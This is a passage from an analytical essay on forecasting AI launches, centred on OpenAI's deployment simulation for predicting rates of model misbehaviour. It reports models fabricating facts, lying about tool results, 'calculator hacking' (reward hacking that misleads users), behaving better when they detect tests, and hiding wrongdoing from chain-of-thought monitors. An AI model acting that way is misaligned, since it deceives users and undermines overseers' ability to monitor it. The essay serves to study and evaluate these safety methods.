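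All these predictions used only information available before anyone had shared the post. Many researchers who report better results watch a post's early spread before predicting the rest, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Peeking works because posts that are popular early tend to stay popular. It can help a company adjust its plans after a launch, but not decide what to build. It is also better at predicting which of many posts will do well than how widely people will adopt one product, because the size of a market is hard to estimate from early figures, as the Bass model shows.

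Early sales can even be a bad sign, depending on who is buying. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that some customers systematically buy new products that flop, so their early purchases are a strong signal of failure. An AI company could check its logs to see whether the keenest users of a new feature were also the keenest users of features the company has since removed.

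### What carries over to AI products

The experiments suggest that developers should give a wide range when predicting how many people will use a new kind of product. They do not support the OpenAI staff who dismissed a guess of a million ChatGPT users as wildly optimistic.

The comparison with songs best fits a product's first weeks. Many people tried ChatGPT because others had posted their conversations with it, much as visitors to Music Lab clicked on songs that others had downloaded. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their website. Advertising and press coverage add to it in real markets, while visitors to the website could take part only once and could not share opinions.

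But people who use an AI product for work soon learn whether it helps them. A programmer can try a popular coding tool for an afternoon and go back to the old one. Repeated use should therefore make quality matter more to success than it did in the Music Lab experiments, at least for practical tools. Repeated use may have less effect on the success of companion chatbots, whose users can't easily check whether the product is good for them.

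The Twitter result has a rough parallel in a company's existing audience. When OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI first released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no such audience, so the most useful kind of evidence was largely missing. An existing audience makes it likely that many people will try a product, but it is a weaker sign that they will keep using it, as Sora's decline showed.

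AI launches may be even harder to predict than posts. In the simulations, each person who shared a post prompted fewer than one other person to share it on average, so every cascade died out. But a product can keep growing for years if each user brings in more than one other, and small errors in estimating that rate then compound. If each group of new users brings in a group 1.1 times as large, the tenth group after the first will be 2.6 times the size of the first. If the multiplier is 1.3, it will be almost 14 times the size.

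### How often tested ideas succeed

Software companies have run enough A/B tests to measure how well their staff predict what will improve a product. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) summarised the results at Microsoft, where teams had built features they believed would be useful. About a third of the features significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference to it and a third made it significantly worse.

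The success rate was lower at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* puts it at about 10 to 20 percent, in line with other search engines. Kohavi attributes Bing's low rate to the years its engineers had already spent improving it, which presumably used up the easy gains. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* lists a rate of 10 percent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Kohavi said in a podcast interview, excerpted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi*, that he and his colleagues were often "humbled by how bad we are at predicting the outcome".

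Staff also underrate good ideas. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, but nobody had recognized its value before the test.

Even these success rates include some false successes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. With typical settings, tests detect 80 percent of the good ideas and wrongly identify 2.5 percent of the others as improvements. The company gets 80 real successes and about 22 false ones, so roughly 22 percent of its apparent successes are false. GrowthBook gives the same figure for companies with a success rate of 10 percent. At Microsoft's rate of 33 percent, only about 6 percent would be false.

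A low success rate doesn't prove that the teams were overconfident. If a test costs $1,000 and a successful idea earns $50,000, an idea with a 10 percent chance of working is well worth testing, and a team can run such tests expecting nine out of ten to fail. Judging whether a team was overconfident requires probabilities recorded before each test.

Kohavi notes that Bing had more success with features that competitors had already tested and released than with its own ideas. An AI company that copies a rival's popular feature should therefore assume a higher base rate of success than one that invents a new kind of product, although the rival may already have won over many of the likely users.

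These figures come from tests of mostly small website changes, and they cover only whether each change improved the measure it was meant to improve. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a success by that standard. The rates are a reasonable starting point for predicting whether a redesigned menu will increase daily use. They don't measure how often a change that passes its test does harm that the test didn't track.

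### How often new products fail

Empirical studies since 1977 have put the failure rate of new products at 40 percent or less, according to *New Product Failure Rates* (2013) by Castellion and Markham. Business writers often claim that the rate is 80 percent or more, which Castellion and Markham call a persistent myth. They attribute it partly to people's readiness to believe what everyone else repeats and partly to self-interest, since consultants who sell advice on launching products, for example, have no reason to correct an alarming figure.

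The low success rates in A/B tests do not contradict this, because most ideas never become products. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, launches 20 of them and succeeds with 12. Its failure rate is 40 percent for launches and 88 percent for ideas. A forecaster asked about a finished product should use the failure rate for launches, since the company has already discarded its worst ideas.

Researchers also have to decide when a launched product has failed, and withdrawal is an unreliable sign. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to continue with a failing launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing. Neither better information nor setting their own stopping rules in advance, at the time of launch, greatly reduced it. A count of withdrawn products would therefore miss failures that companies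 keep on the market. It would also include some products withdrawn for other reasons, such as Sora, whose chips OpenAI wanted for other work.

Calculating a failure rate for AI releases would require a full list of launches and their outcomes. The AI Incident Database can't provide one because it leaves out releases that caused no trouble. Compiling the list would be a large job even for one company. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), published by OpenAI, reports that the company released a new feature or capability roughly every three days, or about 120 a year. OpenAI could publish such a list, with the number of people still using each feature after a year, without revealing anything about how its models work.

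### Whether benchmark gains predict growth in use

Developers usually know a model's benchmark scores before release, so the scores would be a convenient way to forecast adoption. Mokski and Sarkar, two researchers at OpenAI, tested this on the company's business customers. Their main finding, in OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), was that larger gains on a benchmark called GDPval went with faster growth in the use of the company's most capable models.

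*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, so the benchmark is a more plausible predictor of business use than a test of school mathematics.

Mokski and Sarkar studied users of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans around three releases in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. Weekly requests per active user to the most capable models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold, so the share going to the most capable models grew about 2.5-fold.

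They then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the relevant GDPval tasks. Newsroom America reports a correlation of 0.34. Squaring that gives 0.12, so the benchmark gains account for about an eighth of the variation in growth between departments. A forecaster who used those gains would reduce the typical error by only 6 percent, compared with assuming every department would grow at the average rate.

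Even that weak relationship is uncertain, because the sample has only 19 departments. If they behave like a random sample, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.14 to 0.69. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Mokski and Sarkar conclude only that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't capture everything that affects it.

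The result also concerns differences between departments, whereas a company most needs to forecast overall use. If a model improved equally for every department and tripled everyone's use, the correlation would not help predict that growth, even though the improvement had caused all of it. Use might instead grow everywhere because OpenAI raised its limits or changed its default model.

Comparisons between different companies' models have produced mixed results. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point gain in measured intelligence was associated with 20 percent more traffic from software developers in October 2026, down from nearly 69 percent in late 2025. If the estimate is right, a company that forecast its traffic from the 2025 relationship would have expected more than three times the growth it got from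 each gain.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis, found no detectable link between benchmark score and use among 26 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The model with the best benchmark score ranked fifth in use, and the most used model scored below the median. The interval around the result is wide, ranging from half as much use to about 49 percent more with each 10-point gain in score, so it doesn't conflict with the estimate of 20 percent. The sample also includes only models already among the 50 most used, and leaving out weak models that nobody wanted would hide much of any real relationship.

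Price probably explains part of the gap between scores and use. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80 percent of the volume on OpenRouter went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 percent to models priced at $5 or more. Selland was testing the idea that leading companies now supply more capability than most customers can use. The figures fit that idea, but they would look much the same if customers needed the best models only for a few hard tasks. Developers who want one company's best model can also buy it directly from that company, and OpenRouter's figures don't include those purchases.

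A developer can also predict a product's use correctly and still be wrong about its benefits. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on businesses' growing use of ChatGPT. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) pointed out that a small table in the report showed no statistically significant correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Revenue depends on many other things, so customers may still have gained, but the result is a reason not to treat rising use as evidence that a release did what its developer hoped.

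### A base rate from four releases

Developers often have only a handful of cases from which to estimate the base rate of a rare event. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation covered four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (The Daily Pac, 2026) reports that one new kind of misbehaviour, known as calculator hacking, appeared in that period. With so few cases, it is hard to estimate how likely the next release is to bring another new kind.

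The obvious answer is one in four, but this method breaks down with small numbers. If none of the four releases had brought a surprise, it would give a probability of zero, which nobody should believe after four cases. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, avoids the problem. If an event has happened in k of n cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is:

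(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/3

The rule assumes that before the first case, every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary releases to the record, one with a surprise and one without.

Under the same assumption, after one surprise in four releases, there is a 95 percent chance that the underlying rate of surprises is between 5 and 72 percent. That range runs from about one surprise in every 20 releases to a surprise in most of them. A common method that makes no starting assumption gives an even wider range, from 0.6 to 81 percent.

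The answer also depends on which releases the forecaster includes and what counts as a surprise. Each row of the table applies the same rule to a different choice.

| Releases counted | What counts as a surprise | Cases | Estimate for the next release | 95% range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-5-series releases | A new kind of misbehaviour | 1 of 4 | 33% | 5–72% |
| The same four | Also any reaction OpenAI admitted underestimating | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |
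| The same four and five major GPT-4o updates | New or sharply worse misbehaviour | 2 of 9 | 27% | 7–56% |
| About 80 features of all kinds | A new kind of misbehaviour | 1 of 80 | 2% | 0.3–7% |

The second row adds GPT-5's launch, when OpenAI underestimated how much users would miss GPT-4o. The third adds the sycophantic update of April 2025. If the late March version, which was also too flattering, counts as well, the estimate rises from 27 to 36 percent. The last row assumes that OpenAI kept releasing something every three days for eight months and that none of its other releases misbehaved in a new way.

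All four estimates can be reasonable because they measure different things. A team needs one of the first three to decide how many people to have on call for the next model release, but should use the last to decide whether every small feature requires a full safety review, because most features do not involve a new model.

However, a forecaster shouldn't choose cases by how they turned out. Adding only the April update to the four GPT-5 releases would give two surprises in five cases and an estimate of 43 percent, but people remember that update because it went wrong. A fair count must also include the GPT-4o updates that attracted no attention, as the third row does.

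The starting assumption matters almost as much as the data. Suppose a safety team expects about one release in ten to bring a serious surprise, based on long experience with other software, and gives that belief the same weight as ten observed releases. Adding the four GPT-5 releases, one of which brought a surprise, gives 2 surprises in 14, or 14 percent. A team with no such experience would get 33 percent from the same four releases.

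The rule also wrongly treats the releases as independent draws from a fixed rate. OpenAI trains each model with knowledge of the last one's faults, which should make repeats less likely, but newer models can also do more, which gives them new ways to misbehave. Some faults may have gone unnoticed, which would make the true count higher than one.

If the true rate is around one in three, OpenAI would need about 85 comparable releases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which would take about 14 years at the pace of those eight months.

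## Forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

A developer learns faster by predicting how often a new model will show each of many behaviours than by counting surprises from one release to the next, because a single launch tests all the predictions but adds only one case to the count. OpenAI made such predictions using deployment simulation and published the inaccurate ones along with the accurate ones.

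### How deployment simulation works

The company replays real conversations with a model it has not yet released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Researchers pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in a setting as close to the real ChatGPT as the researchers can make it.
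3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix a grader for each behaviour, a set of instructions that another model uses to decide whether an answer counts. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

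Graders flagged 25.1 of every 100,000 replayed GPT-5.4 answers as hateful, and 39.0 of every 100,000 real answers after release. Each replay covers a single answer. Simulating several exchanges in a row did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Ordinary safety tests use prompts that researchers chose for their tendency to cause bad behaviour. The tests show which of two models handles hard cases better, but not how often bad behaviour will occur in real use. Models can also recognise these tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in every group of ordinary tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, ordinary tests will make it look safer than it is.

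The final check compares a grader's verdicts with more verdicts from the same grader, so it can miss errors the grader makes both times. Suppose 5 answers in 100,000 are hateful, and the grader flags those and 10 harmless ones. The grader will report about 15 both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is a third of the reported one. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, but the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

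The graders for deception also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They will miss deception that a model leaves out of its reasoning. This problem may grow, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there.

### The results for the GPT-5 series

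The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, developers using the API and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of what people do with the models.

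The forecasts covered 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of content that OpenAI disallows and most of the rest were forms of deception. There was one forecast per behaviour for each of the three later models, or 60 in total. The table shows eight of the behaviours for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one answer from the model.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Forecast off by a factor of |
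|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

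The simulation did best on lying about tools (misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result), where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. But the five largest errors among the 20 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

#### Direction of change

OpenAI compared the simulation with its usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. Among comparable cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54 percent). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases (74 percent) and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27 (59 percent).

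Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a failing, because a test that every model passes cannot predict an increase. The test predicted the wrong direction in only the other three cases, and the simulation made the same mistake in one of them.

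#### The assumption that nothing changes

A forecaster can also simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption, and a formula for scoring it. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability p, and graders then find it in K of N answers, the forecast's loss is:

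Loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower loss is better, and the loss is especially high when a behaviour forecast to be very rare happens often. On average across the 20 behaviours, the simulation's loss was slightly higher than the no-change assumption's. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

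Three of the 20 behaviours decided the outcome. With losses multiplied by 100,000 for readability, the simulation was 100 points worse than the rival method on fabricated facts, 97 points better on lying about tools and 57 points worse on calculator hacking. Across all 20 behaviours, it was 65 points worse. Without calculator hacking, it would still have been worse, but by only 8 points.

OpenAI also reports that its forecasts for the series had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that assuming no change would also have given a median error of about 1.5, with a largest error of a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the forecasts. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates across the 60 cases is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Fabricated facts are dozens of times as common as extremism in every model, so any method that accounts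 for this difference will produce a high correlation.

The researchers point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on rates that change, and nobody knows before a release which ones will, so a developer can act only on the simulation's predictions. By the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's measured rate for 8 behaviours, and it was closer than the no-change assumption for 4 of them.

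OpenAI now reduces this problem by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. If the simulations understate both models' abusiveness by 40 percent, the comparison between the models is still right.

### Calculator hacking

ChatGPT can use a browser tool to look things up. In calculator hacking, the model uses that tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. If a user asked how many hours there are in 37 weeks, for example, the model would multiply 37 by 168 in the browser. The answer may well be correct, but the user is misled about how the model got it.

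OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most frequent kind of misaligned behaviour in the study.

Researchers later ran the automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found that it would have revealed the behaviour in advance. This is the best evidence that the method can catch something nobody was looking for, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit.

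Once the behaviour was on the list, the simulation greatly underestimated how often it would occur. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, which would have meant the behaviour nearly disappeared. The observed rate was 35.2, three times GPT-5.2's.

To find out why, the researchers separated two sources of error. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own conversations, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the artificial setting. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, and any difference between the two had to come from what people were asking. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. For example, if the setting halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

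Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated answers through a different software pipeline from the one that served real users, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the team proposed this explanation after the error, and only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

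#### Models that use many tools

The setting is harder to reproduce for programming agents, which may call hundreds of tools during one task. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They could not let an unreleased model act on live systems because it might do the damage they were trying to predict.

At first, a judging model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones. This tests the simulator on a model already in use, which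 is easier than predicting the behaviour of a new model that may call different tools.

### Which forecasts came before the outcome

The researchers produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after people had used the models. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. It reports that none of its members looked at the outcomes until the next day. It then found and corrected two mistakes in the data for the rival methods.

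The table gives the p-value for each comparison. A lower value is stronger evidence that the simulation was better.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first set, the only one from around the time of release, did not convincingly beat either rival. The paper says it preceded the release, although the model's system card is dated 5 March. This discrepancy hardly matters, because the conversations the team used for checking began on 12 March.

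The corrections made the simulation look worse. One error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption seem much less accurate than it was. Without the public registration, readers would have seen only the final results. The researchers say the final result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though its p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

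The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above roughly 3 per 100,000 turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The conclusion therefore assumes that the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least 10 times. OpenAI has reported testing this assumption on only one real case, calculator hacking.

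### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's private data. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll also included two older models, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

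Having a new model respond to old conversations can reveal faults that the people in them never encountered. When GPT-5.1 answered messages from the public WildChat dataset, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use. An outside auditor could therefore have discovered it without OpenAI's logs, but only with access to the model, which outsiders often don't get until release day.

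Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, most of which are among the six, though a few extreme misses may have dominated one average and not the other. Worse estimates for the six are unsurprising, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

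Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Some of the worst things a model could do may be too rare for any replay to catch. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is:

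1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 9.5 percent

Yet the same failure would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

| Frequency of the failure | Chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million | Expected cases in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 |

A sample with no failures does not rule out rare ones. A developer that finds none in a million conversations can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which could still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, it would need to replay about 30 million. OpenAI says its own experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

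A developer can replay fewer conversations by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million. Replaying 100,000 conversations about weapons would produce about 10 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. OpenAI's researchers suggest this for future versions. But the method depends on knowing where failures occur, and would miss an unexpected one, such as a failure that occurs only when someone writes in Morse code. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

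#### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst prompts in a much larger set will be. Testers estimate the probability that the model will answer each prompt harmfully. If that probability is 0.2 percent, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see a harmless answer, but the estimate still shows how risky the prompt is.

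The method first turns each prompt's probability of failure, p, into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above s. For the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls along a nearly straight line:

ln S(s) ≈ a × s + b

The tester estimates a and b from the top few scores. To forecast the score that only one prompt in n will exceed, the tester sets S(s) to 1/n and solves for s:

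s = −(ln n + b) / a

In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.4 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| How rare a prompt this dangerous is | Score | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −2.62 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.82 | 0.2% | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.02 | 6% | Extrapolated |
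| 1 in 1 million | −0.62 | 16% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 10 million | −0.22 | 29% | Extrapolated |

The developer has probably not seen a harmful answer, but can predict that the worst of a million prompts will produce one about 16 percent of the time.

This forecast works only if the line stays straight and the test contains the same kinds of prompts as real use. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is in Morse code and gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of including one, so the line will almost certainly describe only ordinary prompts. A million real prompts will include about 10 in Morse code. Each of those has a 50 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, well above the predicted maximum of about 16 percent.

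Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind with real messages. They estimated the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word when given WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

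#### Training a model to be predictable

If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula that uses only common prompts can give a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could become predictable by becoming reliably dangerous, so they block any adjustment that would raise a task's risk score.

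They tried this mainly in two artificial settings. In the first, a language model has to keep a password secret. This training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell roughly eightfold. Training the model only to be safer, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

In the second, a program moves around a grid that contains rare traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to do the task well. It did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards. The error then fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

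The gains on the toxic WildChat prompts were smaller. With a version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible, the squared error typically fell by a factor of 3.3, which reduced the usual error to a little over half its previous size. The largest language models Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. The method also needs a score for each harm, so it cannot help with a failure nobody has thought of.

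### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts from deployment simulation in several system cards before the outcomes were known. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's answers would not violate the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The study later measured 63.4, about 1.4 times the estimate. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts because the simulation left out other safeguards.

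The comparison is rough because the company changed its pipeline between the two measurements. With the improved simulation, its forecast for harassment was 36.5, which was further from the result than its original forecast. A more realistic simulation can make an individual forecast worse if it removes one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 turns. It called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Two months later, the GPT-5.6 card said OpenAI could not fairly compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates because the pipeline had changed too much. The company said it would make such checks a priority for future cards.

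In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. That is 85 percent lower than the figure in the GPT-5.5 card. But OpenAI also predicted no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5, so nearly all of the difference must come from how it measured harassment.

This undermines the main benefit of publishing rates. The method's fifth step requires the same measurements before and after release, and a forecast that nobody can score is little better than a vague one. OpenAI could keep a frozen copy of each version of the pipeline until it has checked that version's forecasts, even after building a better version.

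The GPT-5.6 card reports that when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This suggests the setting had become more realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the researchers already had the conversations they were trying to reproduce.

The card predicted only two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content would rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns, and bad responses on mental health would fall from about 30 to 20. OpenAI released the model because it judged that the rate of disallowed sexual content was still low. However, the significance test allowed a 10 percent chance of a false positive in each category and did not correct for the number of categories. With ten categories, it would find about one change by chance even if nothing had changed.

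The GPT-6 Astra card describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result helps in choosing between the two models, but it does not predict how often either will misbehave in public use, where the tasks may differ.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The method relies on people using the next model as they used the last one, which was roughly true within the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a release that suddenly lets people do something new. For example, few people ask a chatbot to book theatre tickets until it can, so old conversations offer few chances to test whether a new model would book the wrong ones.

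The rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week while one model was in use than they changed when the next model arrived. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. But past conversations, however they are chosen, can't include what people will ask after a news event or once they discover an unforeseen use.

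Deployment simulation estimates how often a behaviour occurs per answer. It does not predict how many people will use the model or what they will think of it. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a replay of past conversations could have counted flattering answers, given a suitable grader, but it could not have shown how users would feel about the flattery. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, users protested against the loss of the old model, a reaction that would not have appeared in any sample of GPT-5's answers.

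## What outside forecasters, employee markets and AI systems predicted

Replayed conversations also cannot show how rivals will respond to a release. OpenAI asked outside forecasters about this before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### The forecasters OpenAI hired for GPT-4

OpenAI worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI developers and lead them to lower their safety standards. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the timing of the release, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect concrete indicators of this risk.

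The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, and did not delay further. The system card does not explain why. On publicity, the company wrote that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch may achieve little when people can easily try a new capability. It did not name these releases, but ChatGPT fits the description.

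OpenAI released GPT-4 after its own forecasters had told it that waiting would ease the competition it feared. The decision may still have been right, since a small reduction in risk might not have justified keeping the model from users for half a year. The system card does not include the forecasters' estimate of how large the reduction would be.

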